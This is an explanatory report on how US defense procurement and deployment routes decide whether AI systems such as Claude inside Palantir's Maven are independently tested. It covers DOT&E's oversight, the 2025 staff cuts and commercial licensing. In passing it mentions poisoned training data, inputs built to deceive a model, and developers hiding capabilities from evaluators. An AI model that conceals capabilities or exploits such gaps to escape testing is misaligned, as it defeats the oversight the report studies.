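# How procurement and deployment routes decide which AI systems are independently evaluated

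## What independent evaluation is and what makes it compulsory

Governments buy AI in several ways. A military department may order it as part of a weapon, license a product that private companies already use, pay a developer for a prototype, or rent a model as a cloud service. The public uses the same models through apps and through APIs, interfaces that let one company's software send requests to another company's model. Each route has its own rules on testing, reporting and review, so the route a system takes often determines whether anyone other than its seller examines it.

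In July 2025 the US Department of Defense (DoD), also called the Department of War since that September, gave the AI company Anthropic a two-year prototype agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's model Claude also reached the department's classified networks separately, inside the software company Palantir's Maven Smart System. In *Military AI Policy by Contract*, Tillipman (2026) describes both routes and argues that nobody can tell whether a developer's conditions on military use are enforceable without knowing who holds the contract and how the model reaches its user. Whether a model is independently evaluated depends on much the same facts.

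Independent evaluation means testing or review of a system by people who neither built it nor answer to those who want it fielded. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) uses "evaluation" broadly, for any work that measures or analyzes the properties of a model, a system or the organization that runs it, and "verification" for confirming a particular claim, such as how much computing power a developer used in training. Outsiders have done little verification of AI companies, partly because the companies have seldom made claims specific enough to check.

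### Four activities that share a name

In operational testing, typical users try a system under realistic conditions to learn whether it works in its mission. *Title 10* of the U.S. Code, which covers the armed forces, defines operational testing as a field test of weapons, equipment or munitions under realistic combat conditions, and the evaluation of the results. Testers can discover that crews ignore a targeting aid's warnings, or that the aid stops recognizing vehicles in heavy rain. But they can stage only a limited number of conditions, so they tend to miss rare failures, as well as weaknesses that only a determined attacker would look for.

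Security authorization is a formal decision that an information system is secure enough to run on government networks. In the process described by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2021), part of the US Commerce Department, a senior official must decide whether the security, privacy and supply-chain risk of running the system is acceptable. Under older NIST guidance, assessors first check that the system's security controls work as intended. They can find an unprotected database or a missing log, but they don't check the quality of the model's answers, so a chatbot running on a secure server can still invent court rulings.

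The decision also applies only to a particular setting. Courtney (2026), in *The AI Acquisition Nexus*, notes that authorization on the US Army's enterprise network does not carry over to devices in the field, which need their own assessment. Courtney, a Navy officer, worries more that DoD's security and testing rules for AI operate separately. A system could pass its performance tests, including tests with unfamiliar inputs, and still fail under a deliberate attack.

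Conformity assessment is part of European product law. Before a high-risk AI system goes on the EU market, its provider, or in some cases an outside organization, checks it against the EU AI Act's requirements on matters such as data quality, documentation and human oversight. An assessor can catch a system that lacks usable instructions or that its operator cannot override. But the assessment covers the product and the purpose its provider declared, so an assessor who has done the job properly may still know nothing about the office where the system will be used.

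Testing for dangerous capabilities looks at a model more than at a finished product. Testers try to establish how far the model could help someone break into computer networks, say, or make a biological weapon. In the US government this work falls to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a part of NIST that tests frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time, under voluntary agreements with developers. By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers frequently gave it versions with safeguards reduced or removed. (A model that refuses every question about malware reveals little about how much malware it could write.)

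Testers who get a model to produce a working attack have shown that it can do so. If they fail, either the model cannot do it or they did not find the way to make it. Brundage and colleagues say that a test lasting a few weeks can catch dangerous capabilities that standard methods bring out, but will miss those that take more skilled coaxing and anything the developer has chosen to conceal. A test that finds no dangerous capabilities also does not show whether the model will do the job a hospital or a headquarters wants done.

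### Whom the evaluator answers to

Independence comes in degrees. The developer knows a system best but also has the most to gain from releasing it. Brundage and colleagues describe pressure on safety teams inside AI companies to narrow their scope or sign off early to meet a launch date. Some companies have an internal audit team that is separate from the product teams and may call it independent, but Brundage and colleagues do not consider this independence.

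A contractor that the developer pays is more independent than the developer's own staff, though how much more depends largely on who awards the next contract. Even when the fee does not depend on the result, the contractor may suspect that future work does. Financial auditors have long known this problem, and rules in other fields commonly treat a client that supplies more than 10% or 15% of a firm's fees as a threat to the firm's judgment. Brundage and colleagues doubt that such a limit would suit frontier AI, where an auditor has so few possible clients. Taking no money does not fully solve the problem. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) points out that the company controls the terms whether it hires the evaluator or merely agrees to let one in.

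The buyer's program office, the team that manages the purchase, wants a system that works. But it also has a schedule and a budget to defend, and a manager who has spent three years on a program has an incentive not to report that the system fails.

Some buyers therefore keep a separate office for testing. In DoD, this is the office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E). Under the U.S. Code, the Director is independent of the officials responsible for acquisition and may report views directly to the Secretary of Defense without anyone's approval. The Director still works for the department. The President can remove the Director but must give both houses of Congress the reasons.

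The evaluators furthest from the transaction are bodies that belong to neither buyer nor seller: a regulator, another agency, a nonprofit laboratory, or one of the organizations that EU states designate to carry out conformity assessments. Even these bodies may not be fully independent of the companies they evaluate. The EU-designated organizations charge fees to the manufacturers they examine. CAISI has no stake in a DoD purchase, but the Secretary of Commerce has made it industry's main government contact for testing, and it gets pre-release access by agreement with the companies.

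NASA has a stricter standard, which predates AI. *Who Can Say No?* (2026), a paper on control over frontier AI, reports that when a software failure could endanger astronauts, NASA has the software checked by a separate team with its own managers and budget. Few of the arrangements above would meet all three conditions. Even DOT&E seems to meet the budget condition only in part, because under the U.S. Code the money for operational tests comes from the funds for the system being tested, although the Director must approve the planned level of funding. A DoD manual cited by Courtney also requires the government's test data to be independent of the data the contractor used for training, because a model will do well on examples it has already seen.

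### Access and the power to delay

Even a wholly independent evaluator can learn very little about a model. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) notes, in a survey of earlier research, that developers decide who may examine their models and in what form. Researchers who probe a model without an invitation risk losing their accounts or facing legal threats. Most outsiders get black-box access, which lets them send inputs and read outputs but is too limited for many rigorous audits. Deeper access might include the model's weights (the numbers set in training that determine its behavior), a version without safeguards, internal risk assessments, or interviews with staff.

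Independent evaluation also costs money. Brundage and colleagues estimate that an audit at the lowest of their four levels of assurance would cost $300,000 to $600,000, though they warn that this figure is highly uncertain. At that level, auditors rely largely on what the company tells them. At the next level, which might cost $1 million or more, they would rely mainly on evidence they had gathered themselves over several months, and would confirm that the model they tested is the one the company deploys. That check is easy to overlook, but it matters a great deal when one model is deployed by several routes.

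In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let independent evaluators work inside their laboratories with privileges like those of employees. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) recommends that such agreements set out evaluators' access rights in advance and let evaluators request more access, so that a company cannot narrow a review once it starts to produce unwelcome findings.

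*Who Can Say No?* finds a different gap in Anthropic's promise, which would let evaluators in but has no clause allowing them to stop anything. The paper proposes giving that power to someone the laboratory cannot dismiss. The power matters because once people have built their work around a system, withdrawing it becomes hard, whatever an evaluator finds. Tillipman cites a *Washington Post* report that military commanders depended so heavily on Claude that if Anthropic had ordered them to stop using it, the administration would have used government powers to keep it until a replacement was available.

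Partial versions of this power exist. For the largest US weapons programs, DoD may not make its final decision to go beyond a low initial rate of production until DOT&E has reported to the Secretary and Congress. Once the report is delivered, DoD can go ahead even if the findings are damning.

### How the US government buys

The Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) is the main rulebook for US federal contracts. A FAR contract is a binding purchase of goods or services with standard clauses and a standard way to settle disputes. Tillipman explains that during a dispute the company must usually keep working and pursue its claim afterwards, generally for money. The FAR has simplified rules for buying commercial products and services, which are those a company sells or offers to the general public. Agencies must prefer commercial products and services where they meet the need. For these purchases,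 the government often accepts the seller's ordinary license, which Courtney notes can restrict use to specific programs, users or environments.

DoD can also sign binding agreements that lie outside the FAR. The most common is the other transaction agreement, often used for prototypes, in which the parties negotiate the safeguards within the limits of federal law. These agreements appeal in part to companies that have never sold to the military. In *Attracting Commercial Artificial Intelligence Firms to Support National Security Through Collaborative Contracts*, Bowne (2023) surveyed and interviewed decision-makers at AI firms and found that they saw DoD as an attractive customer despite its traditional contract rules. They preferred deals that were flexible, negotiable and quick to sign. Because the safeguards are negotiable, the parties can also omit outside testing.

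The prime contractor holds the deal with the government, and subcontractors supply part of the work to the prime. An AI developer may be neither, having only licensed its model to the prime under a commercial agreement that the government never signed. The developer's own agreement with the government, if it has one, may then not determine how people in the field use the model. An official who wants to examine the model may have to rely on the developer's voluntary cooperation, because the developer has no obligations to the government under the prime's deal.

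### Five triggers, four questions

A trigger is the fact that makes an evaluation duty apply. Five kinds recur in American and European practice.

| Trigger | Example |
|---|---|
| Contract type | A developer signs a prototype agreement outside the FAR, and the testing terms are largely those that the two sides negotiate. |
| Program size or category | A missile program counts as a major defense acquisition program, so DOT&E must approve its operational test plan. |
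| Intended use | A US civilian agency makes a model's output a principal basis for granting benefits, which brings the system under the rules for "high-impact AI". |
| Sale or release | A company makes a model available in the EU for the first time, and most of its duties under the AI Act begin. |
| Measured capability | The National Security Agency (NSA) finds that a model's hacking ability exceeds a classified threshold and designates it a "covered frontier model". |

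Meeting a threshold that triggers an evaluation does not always compel a developer to cooperate. The NSA's threshold comes from Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, which the White House issued in June 2026. A developer cannot opt out of the NSA's assessment or its label (Breaking Defense, 2026), but it can refuse to give the government early access to the model.

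Triggers are also proxies for risk, and proxies become less accurate over time. Early rules for frontier AI relied on the computing power used in a model's initial training, because officials could quantify it. Brundage and colleagues point out that later training stages and the computing power a model uses while answering now matter more than they did, so initial training compute has become a weaker measure of what a model can do. A program's price is also a weak proxy, because a cheap software subscription can give far more soldiers access to a model than will ever use an expensive missile.

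Even when a rule calls for outside evaluation, its effect is uncertain. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) notes that a NIST risk profile for generative AI and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models both call for independent external assessors under certain conditions. It also notes that experts have reached little consensus on what those assessors should examine or how to disclose and act on the results.

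Each case raises four questions: what triggers the evaluation, who evaluates and whom they answer to, what the evaluation covers, and what goes unevaluated. The last usually takes the most research, because a system can go unevaluated without anyone breaking a rule. The official who authorized the server may never have been responsible for testing the model. Or the developer may have replaced the model since it was tested. Brundage and colleagues found that companies frequently update their systems without giving outsiders the access they would need to reassess the risk.

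## Weapons programs and the rapid fielding route

Large weapons programs carry the strongest duty of independent evaluation of any route by which AI reaches the US government. Congress created DOT&E in 1983, after M16 rifles jammed in combat in Vietnam and an Army antiaircraft gun, the Sergeant York, failed in tests. A 1986 law required live-fire testing of weapons, and in 1994 Congress assigned DOT&E to monitor it. *Pentagon Cuts to DOT&E Could Endanger Troops*, an analysis by the nonprofit Project On Government Oversight (POGO), recounts that an Air Force colonel, James Burton, struggled for years to get the Army to fire real antitank weapons at a Bradley fighting vehicle loaded with fuel and ammunition, as it would be in combat. The Army controlled the tests of the vehicle it was buying.

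### From test plan to full production

Each military department has its own operational test agency, which usually runs the tests while DOT&E supervises. The U.S. Code's *Test and Evaluation* chapter requires the Director to approve a major program's test plan in writing before operational testing starts. Afterward, the Director reports whether the testing was adequate and whether the results confirm that the system is effective and suitable for combat. Congress receives the same report as the Secretary of Defense, who may attach comments but may not edit it.

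A covered weapon cannot go beyond low-rate initial production until initial operational testing is complete. This small first batch is, according to POGO, a tenth of the total purchase in many cases. An assessment based only on simulation or program documents does not satisfy the rule. DoD can still send a system into operational use early, and the Director then need only report to Congress "as soon as practicable". POGO notes that DoD went ahead with the F-35 fighter although the reports described serious deficiencies.

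The law also bars the system contractor's employees from helping to conduct the required operational test, unless DoD plans for them to operate, maintain or support the system in combat. That exception could matter for AI, since a developer's engineers may well keep updating a model after delivery. A contractor that helped develop the system may not help set the criteria for evaluating it. DOT&E may not hire such a firm as an adviser on the test unless the Director finds in writing that enough safeguards exist to keep the firm impartial. DoD's Inspector General reviews each waiver.

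These rules apply automatically to major defense acquisition programs. PolicyRisk's *Major Defense Acquisition Programs*, an unofficial copy of the current statute, gives the cost thresholds as $1 billion for research, development and testing or $4.5 billion for procurement, in 2024 dollars. Congress raised them in December 2025 from $300 million and $1.8 billion, but the old thresholds were in 1990 dollars, so the real increase is much smaller than it looks.

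For AI, the exclusions matter more than the thresholds. An information system qualifies only if the Secretary designates it, whatever its cost. Highly sensitive classified programs do not qualify, and programs on two faster routes, the middle tier of acquisition and the software acquisition pathway, do not either.

### How a program gets onto the oversight list

The Director can fill some of these gaps by designating other programs as major for testing purposes, according to PolicyRisk's *Director of Operational Test and Evaluation*, a copy of the statute that governs the office. The Director must also monitor all operational testing in DoD and may send observers to any of it, but can approve test plans only for programs that are major by law or by designation.

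Both kinds appear on the Office of the Secretary of Defense's *Test and Evaluation Oversight List*, which DOT&E publishes jointly with the under secretary for research and engineering. A program can be on the list for developmental testing (checks against technical specifications while the design is still changing), operational testing, live-fire testing, or a combination.

Listing a program that the law does not cover is therefore discretionary, so DOT&E scrutinizes an inexpensive AI tool that helps pick targets only if someone chooses to list it. POGO reports that DOT&E has added programs when Congress asked, and that Congress provided the money. At her confirmation hearing in July 2025, Amy Henninger, the nominee for Director, declined to promise to continue this practice.

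### What DoD requires of AI-enabled systems

The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101*, which took effect in December 2024, governs operational and live-fire testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems. It applies to programs on every acquisition pathway, regardless of cost. Testers must evaluate the model as part of the complete system, including the crew. They must also withhold their independent test data from the developer and include unfamiliar cases to see how the model performs when conditions change.

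The program manager must give testers access to the training data and the model's technical specifications, far more than outside researchers usually get from AI companies. Live-fire testing must include attacks on the AI itself, such as poisoned data or inputs designed to deceive it. Testers also examine whether users can predict what the system will do and notice when it goes wrong. Because a model can change or become outdated after delivery, each program needs criteria for when to test it further in the field.

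The manual's guidance suits a model that finds vehicles in drone footage but doesn't cover a chatbot. It concentrates on supervised learning, in which a model learns from labeled examples, and excludes generative AI and reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) until DoD has mature procedures for testing them. Frontier models fall under both exclusions because they are generative and developers train them partly by reinforcement learning. Test plans must still allow for hallucinations, even though these are mainly a problem of generative models.

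The operational testing statute still applies to generative systems in weapons programs, but testers have no required method for the part of these systems that is hardest to test.

DOT&E reviews and approves test plans only for programs on the oversight list. For the other systems the manual covers, the military department's own testers follow the manual, and the department buying the system judges whether they have done enough.

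### The middle tier of acquisition

Congress first authorized the middle tier in 2015 for programs that DoD means to finish in two to five years. It has two versions. Rapid prototyping is for new technology and should, within five years, field a prototype that works in an operational environment and leaves troops with some usable capability. Rapid fielding is for proven technology. Production should begin within six months and fielding end within five years. The deadlines in both versions run from the date DoD approves the requirement, the formal statement of what the system must do.

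The U.S. Code speeds up each step. DoD has at most six months to approve a requirement, and the program skips the Joint Staff's usual requirements process and DoD's main acquisition directive. The senior acquisition official of the military department can make the key decisions or delegate them. The program manager may trade off cost, requirements and schedule in coordination with users and testers, and may seek quick waivers from regulations that seem to add delay without much value. Once a program has fielded something, the senior official can extend it by five years any number of times, so a program can stay indefinitely on a route meant for short projects.

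Every middle-tier program still needs a process for demonstrating and evaluating performance, and for prototypes this must happen in an operational environment. But the statute doesn't require an approver from outside the military department. DOT&E reviews the test plan if the program is on the oversight list; otherwise, approval stays with the department that wants the system.

### The software pathway and a notional targeting AI

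Software has its own route, with one version for applications and another for software embedded in weapons. Under the U.S. Code's *Software acquisition pathways* section, a program should demonstrate within a year of first committing funds that its software is viable for operational use, then deliver new capabilities at least once a year. Programs on this route skip the same requirements process and directive as middle-tier programs. The Secretary of Defense must tailor the role of operational testing to the route, including any thresholds for independent testing, so the statute itself doesn't specify an outside approver.

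The rule on full-rate production would suit software poorly anyway. It depends on the interval between building the first few missiles and building the next thousand. Software has no such interval, because a copy costs almost nothing and an update can reach every user overnight.

In *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?*, Purdue University researchers Lugo and Davis (2026) examined how well this pathway handles AI. They created a hypothetical program for a targeting AI that combines camera images, radar and intercepted signals and recommends targets to a human operator. They followed it through the pathway's planning phase, in which a program team writes its strategies for acquisition, testing, cybersecurity and support. They did the same with a conventional program that plans fuel-efficient flights, to distinguish problems specific to AI from general problems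 with the guidance.

They rated the guidance as explicit, partial or absent at five points in the planning. For the targeting AI, it was explicit only on testing and assurance, and partial on data governance, cybersecurity and traceability, lifecycle management, and human oversight. For example, the rules require the team to protect its training data but do not specify how to document where the data came from or how accurate the labels must be. Teams also lack firm triggers for retraining a model whose performance has drifted. And because no rule clearly requires a record linking each release to its data and model weights, investigators might be unable to tell whether a bad targeting recommendation came from a software bug or from sabotaged data. The flight planner had few of these problems.

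The one good grade is qualified because the AI-specific testing advice comes from supplemental guidance by DoD's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, and the pathway's core instructions do not fully incorporate it. A team that overlooks the supplement may test a learned model as though it were ordinary code.

Lugo and Davis acknowledge that they studied documents rather than a real program's results, and that one person, the author with experience in defense acquisition, assigned all the ratings. Their list of governing documents omits Manual 5000.101, which applies to this pathway too. The manual requires programs to document datasets, track model versions and set criteria for retesting after fielding. Including it might have improved a couple of the "partial" ratings, but would not have helped with a generative model.

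### The cuts of May 2025

On May 27, 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) to eliminate functions that were redundant or not required by statute, and to cut its staff. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, concluded in *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) that the cuts had reduced the office's capacity to oversee testing.

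Between January and June 2026, GAO compared staffing records from before and after the order, interviewed officials in DOT&E and elsewhere in DoD, and reviewed documents from the Institute for Defense Analyses, the nonprofit research center that managed DOT&E's test data. GAO did not retest any weapons or compare the quality of test reports from before and after the order. Much of the evidence on the order's consequences comes from DOT&E's action officers, the staff who follow individual programs. They know the work best, but are describing cuts to their own office.

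The order cut authorized civilian posts from 126 to 30. Fewer people left than those figures suggest, because only 106 of the posts were filled, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns*. The office was back up to 45 positions by September 2025, according to Military Times. Action officers told GAO that they had taken on more programs, or programs in fields they did not know, including electronic warfare. They also lost access to the central store of test data for about two months because the order had stopped the institute's support contract.

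The oversight list shrank from 265 programs in fiscal year 2024 to 173 in 2025, after staying between 237 and 266 for four years. The staff cuts do not account for the whole drop of 92. GAO found that some programs had finished testing, DoD had canceled or merged others, and DOT&E had decided that some no longer needed oversight. The last reason is worrying because an office that has just lost most of its staff has a strong reason to find oversight unnecessary.

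POGO counts 99 removals, compared with GAO's 92, because it looked only at programs marked for operational testing, which fell from 251 in May 2025 to 152 in August. GAO's total also includes programs listed only for live-fire testing. The Army's new rifle, the XM7, for example, lost its operational-test marking but kept its live-fire one, so POGO counts it as removed although it never left the list. If both counts describe the same versions of the list, the number of listed programs without operational-test oversight rose from 14 to 21, which accounts for the difference of seven. Breaking Defense's *Lawmakers press Pentagon on cuts to oversight of key missile defense programs* (2025) reports a third figure, 94, from two Democratic lawmakers. They also start from 251, so they probably used a slightly different version of the list or a different way of counting.

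DOT&E had already found that the XM7 with its electronic sight had a low probability of completing a 72-hour wartime mission without a critical failure. The public knows this because the office published it in an unclassified annual report. By July 31, 2026, DoD had removed all of these reports from DOT&E's web pages, according to a letter from lawmakers that the Office of Senator Warren (2026) released in August. DoD called the removal a security measure. POGO found that anyone with the address could still open the reports and the oversight lists on the site on August 17, although the links to them were gone.

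The middle tier has the widest gap. In February 2026 the oversight list included 15 of roughly 110 active middle-tier efforts, although Congress had given DOT&E $10.6 million in fiscal year 2024 to oversee more of them. The 95 or so efforts not on the list lack DOT&E's review, though the departments' own test agencies may have tested them. GAO reported that action officers feared the military departments could use the route to avoid operational and live-fire testing requirements, but it did not establish that any department had chosen the route for that reason.

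### DoD's case for a smaller office

Hegseth's memo argued that DOT&E had accumulated "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" that slowed weapons delivery, and projected savings of $300 million a year. In November 2025 he made the tradeoff explicit: "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk." The argument is worth considering because troops who wait four extra years for a working jammer are also at risk, and no test report records what happens to them while they wait.

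DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) proposes combining the separate rounds of testing that contractors, developers and operational testers have traditionally run on the same system. DOT&E wants to reuse data from every round and catch faults while they are still cheap to fix. In December 2025, GAO had criticized DoD's test policies for lagging behind leading practice, partly because they did not involve testers early enough.

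GAO's later findings support part of this. The reorganization streamlined some processes, and some removals from the list were routine. But involving testers early requires enough of them, and GAO found that those who remained had more work than they could handle. Reusing the contractor's data also makes it more important for the government to have someone who can spot what is missing from it.

The savings are harder to judge. In the letter that Senator Warren's office released, members of the armed services committees who criticized the reorganization asked who had calculated the $300 million and how. They wrote that, as of May, DoD had not justified the reorganization. By then DOT&E had also missed a deadline to tell Congress how the changes had affected its testing, according to Military Times. It is also unclear whether weapons now arrive faster, because GAO studied oversight and did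 not measure delivery times.

The weakest part of DoD's case is the word "non-statutory", which suggests waste. DOT&E's oversight of middle-tier programs is non-statutory only in the sense that no statute specifically requires it. An order to drop whatever the law does not require therefore most affects the route DoD is using for more and more of its purchases. GAO made no formal recommendations, but it raised the question of whether Congress should require some form of DOT&E oversight for middle-tier programs.

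Congress's defense act of December 2025 requires the Secretary to request enough money for DOT&E to do its job. But it also raises the cost thresholds for major programs and writes the exclusion of the software pathway into their definition, which leaves more to the Director's discretion.

### What this means for AI

GAO studied weapon systems in general, so its numbers can't be used to determine how many AI systems lost DOT&E's oversight, or whether AI programs were affected more than programs for trucks and radars. GAO also did not confirm any case in which the cuts led to a faulty weapon of any kind reaching troops.

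An AI component inside a listed missile or aircraft still gets DOT&E's review, but from a smaller staff. An AI system on the middle tier or the software pathway gets that review only if the office chooses to list the program, and the office now has fewer people to follow up on that choice. Military Times reports that the reorganization eliminated the directorate that handled policy and emerging technologies, though new units for cyber and space grew faster than most of the office. Procedures for generative AI also still need to be written. DOT&E promised in March 2026 to overhaul its test policies and manuals, but it will do so with a much smaller staff than it had when it issued Manual 5000.101.

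For frontier models, the cuts at DOT&E may matter less than the procurement route. Lugo and Davis observe that DoD increasingly gets generative AI through company-wide licenses and commercial platforms, like its chatbot service GenAI.mil, rather than through programs that build systems to military requirements. A model that arrives under a commercial license may never become a weapons program of any size, in which case it would not matter whether DOT&E had enough staff to review its test plan.

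## Commercial purchase and the model inside Maven

US planners used Palantir's Maven Smart System to help identify targets in the bombing of Iran that began on February 28, 2026. Maven started in 2017 as a DoD project to sort drone footage with computer vision. It now combines radar signals, satellite images, intercepted communications and other data into one picture of the battlefield, and suggests which unit should strike a target and with what weapon. According to *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026), Palantir added Claude to Maven in late 2024. Yet the Army gets access to Maven through licenses classified as commercial (Toh and Gledhill, 2025, *How Acquisition Reform Could Make Military AI More Expensive and Less Safe*), which legally puts it in the same broad category as office software.

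### The preference for commercial products

Since the Federal Acquisition Streamlining Act of 1994, agencies have had to find out what the market offers before they pay a contractor to develop something new. GAO explained in its decision on a protest by Palantir that when agencies buy commercially, they may use procedures closer to those of private companies.

The government rewrote the FAR in 2025 and 2026. Part 12 of the *FAR Overhaul*, which covers commercial purchases, keeps the preference for commercial products that meet an agency's needs. Agencies must also require contractors and subcontractors to use commercial components as far as practicable. This gives a company building a military system a reason to license an existing model instead of training its own.

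A product can qualify as commercial before anyone has bought it. According to *Acquiring Commercial Solutions*, a guide from MITRE, a nonprofit that advises the government, the seller only needs to have offered it to the public. A product that isn't on the market yet can also qualify if it will be by the delivery date. Minor modifications for the government don't disqualify a product unless they significantly alter its nongovernmental function or essential characteristics.

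Toh and Gledhill want Congress to narrow the definition. They object most to the words "of a type", which allow a product made mainly for the military to count as commercial if it is of a type that the public or private companies customarily use. Maven seems to draw on data analytics similar to those Palantir sells to companies managing supply chains, but Toh and Gledhill doubt Palantir would ever offer the public a version customized to handle classified information.

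An item's commercial status is hard to remove once DoD has bought it under commercial procedures. Under the Department of War's *Class Deviation—Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 12*, in force since February 2026, that earlier purchase generally serves as proof that the item is commercial. A contracting officer who disagrees must ask the head of the contracting office to review the earlier decision, and the head has 30 days to confirm it or overturn it in writing. For software, the presumption could extend to later versions that the first officer did not examine.

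First-time decisions to label a product commercial get somewhat more scrutiny. Above a cost threshold, the contracting officer must justify the label in writing, and someone more senior must approve it if the seller has modified the product or has offered it but not yet sold it. DoD can skip these steps for "nontraditional" contractors, broadly those without recent DoD work under full federal cost accounting rules, because it may treat their goods as commercial without deciding whether they are. None of these decisions requires anyone to find out how well the product works in combat.

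### What Palantir's lawsuit required

Palantir helped make the preference enforceable. The Army wanted one contractor to design, develop and integrate the next version of its main intelligence system, the Distributed Common Ground System. Palantir, which had a product to sell, sued before the Army awarded the contract.

The trial court found that Palantir had repeatedly told the Army that commercial products could meet its needs. According to the law firm Arnold & Porter (2018), the Army's market research nevertheless seemed limited to new development, as if the Army had already decided. The court saw no sign that the Army had considered how to modify a commercial product or whether it could reasonably relax its requirements.

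In September 2018 a federal appeals court upheld the order against the Army. According to Justia's *Palantir USG, Inc. v. United States* (2018), a buyer must use its market research to determine whether commercial products meet its requirements, could meet them if modified, or could meet them if the requirements changed to a reasonable extent. The government objected that the trial court had added duties to "fully investigate" and "evaluate" the products. The appeals court answered that in context these words meant no more than "determine".

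The ruling neither required the Army to buy from Palantir nor created a duty to test anything. An agency could presumably satisfy it with good research on paper. Schooner, in *Commercial Products and Services*, asked whether the decision raised the bar for market research or changed little, though he thought it appeared to make an old duty more urgent.

In this case, testing did follow. DOT&E reports that Army testers ran a limited user test of two vendors' products in 2018, and that the Army chose one based on the results and worked on the problems the test had found. An advantage of buying existing products is that soldiers can try competing ones before the Army commits to one.

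### Who tests before acceptance

Acceptance is the step at which the government takes ownership of goods or approves a service. *12.208 Contract quality assurance* (2026), the older wording still in the codified FAR in March 2026, required buyers of commercial products to rely on the seller's existing quality system instead of government testing before delivery. The exception was for products that private customers customarily inspect during production.

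DoD's contracting officers now use the overhauled Part 12, which is less strict about products. They must let the seller of a product rely on its own system "to the maximum extent practicable". For commercial services, they must still leave the seller to do all the testing needed before delivery. This may matter for AI, since companies often sell access to a model as a service. The *FAR Overhaul* text of Part 46, on quality assurance, keeps the strict wording for products too, but Part 12 prevails where the two conflict, so its softer wording probably applies.

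Both versions restrict testing only before the seller presents the product. Part 46 also requires agencies to ensure that what they accept meets the contract, and no contract may prevent the government from inspecting. DoD can therefore test a product like Maven on delivery and reject it if it doesn't meet the contract. But if the contract provides access to software and sets no standard of accuracy, an inspector has little basis for rejecting a model that mistakes a bus for a missile launcher.

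The seller can also withhold much of what a tester would want to see. Under Part 12, the government generally may not require a software company to hand over technical information that the company doesn't customarily give the public, which for AI companies includes training data.

### Commercial status and operational testing

Commercial status does not by itself exempt a system from operational testing. Whether the testing statute applies depends on a program's cost, category or designation, and DoD has a separate policy for buying major weapon systems as commercial products, so such a system could still be subject to DOT&E. DoD's older advice to buyers of commercial items assumed that most of the testing would be operational, because the seller had already done much of the technical testing but had not tried the product in a military setting.

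DOT&E has overseen testing of Palantir's software before. The Army chose the company to supply a new data store for the intelligence system at issue in the lawsuit. DOT&E's *Distributed Common Ground System* reports that in 2022 the office refused to approve the Army's operational test plan, which relied on observers' notes, surveys, interviews and screenshots. None of these could establish whether the software's picture of the battlefield was accurate or complete. The Army went ahead with lesser tests, which gave it useful data but did not answer that question.

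DOT&E reported the following year that, despite the refusal, the Army had made the software available to users without formally fielding it. DOT&E's power to reject a test plan had limited value because the Army could run a different kind of test and still let people use the software.

Commercial purchase indirectly makes operational testing less likely. An agency can buy licenses without setting up a weapons program, and an information system counts as a major program only if the Secretary of Defense designates it. Individual contracts are also small by the standards of weapons programs. Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* (2026) puts a September 2024 Army contract to improve Maven at nearly $100 million over five years, a tenth of the development threshold for a major program. *Palantir wins contract to expand access to Project Maven AI tools* (Albon, 2024)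 reported in May 2024 that another five-year contract would extend Maven to thousands of users at five combatant commands, the headquarters that run US operations.

DoD's manual on testing AI covers only programs, and someone renewing a software license may not realize there is a program to test.

### The model inside the product

When DoD used Claude in Maven, its contract for Maven was with Palantir, which had its own agreement with Anthropic. DoD could inspect Maven as Palantir delivered it, with the model inside, by feeding in data and checking the output. It could learn how Anthropic had trained or tested Claude only if Palantir had obtained that information or Anthropic volunteered it. A program manager required by the AI testing manual to give testers the training data can't do so if neither agreement provides it. Toh and Gledhill recommend negotiating for such access before signing.

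Testers would also have needed to know what Claude did in Maven, and public accounts differ. Defense One describes it as an add-on that coordinated Maven's other parts and made the system easier to operate, and notes that much of Maven predates large language models. The New York Times (2026) reported that Claude did not directly create targets but worked with Maven to identify points of interest. Klare writes that commanders could use the combined system to generate target lists and rank them by importance. These descriptions may be compatible, since a model that only sorts and summarizes other programs' findings can still influence which building an officer looks at first.

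A developer can change its model without changing DoD's contract. FAR Part 12 does not require the government to test a new model version, so whether DoD learns of an update depends on Palantir's agreements with the developer and with DoD. Those private agreements might require notice or let the developer update freely.

Palantir has since replaced the model. In October 2026 its chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, said that DoD had already replaced Claude after a dispute with Anthropic over limits on military use, and that the switch had no operational impact. Stan (2026), in *Palantir's Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic's AI*, reports that DoD now uses models from xAI, OpenAI and Google, as well as openly downloadable models such as Nvidia's Nemotron.

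Sankar may well be right that work continued without interruption, especially if Claude was an add-on, but that is not evidence that the new models make the same mistakes as the old one, or fewer. If users choose their own models, two headquarters can run the same Maven system with different models, so test results from one may only partly apply to the other.

### Maven in Iran and the public record of testing

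According to *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026), US Central Command used Claude, through Maven, to produce and rank about 1,000 targets within a day of the campaign's start. Klare cites a White House count of more than 13,000 targets struck in 38 days. Sankar said that planning a day of 1,000 strikes used to take 50 people two weeks, and that one person can now do it in four hours. That is about 14 seconds a strike, although other people may review the plan. DoD policy still requires humans to select every target.

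On the first day, US missiles hit a primary school in Minab and killed 157 people, according to a UN mission. The building had once been part of the military base next door, and US intelligence records did not reflect the change. In March, officials attributed the strike to human error. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* cites military experts who thought the site had probably been on a target list that the US compiled over decades, which would leave a smaller role for AI.

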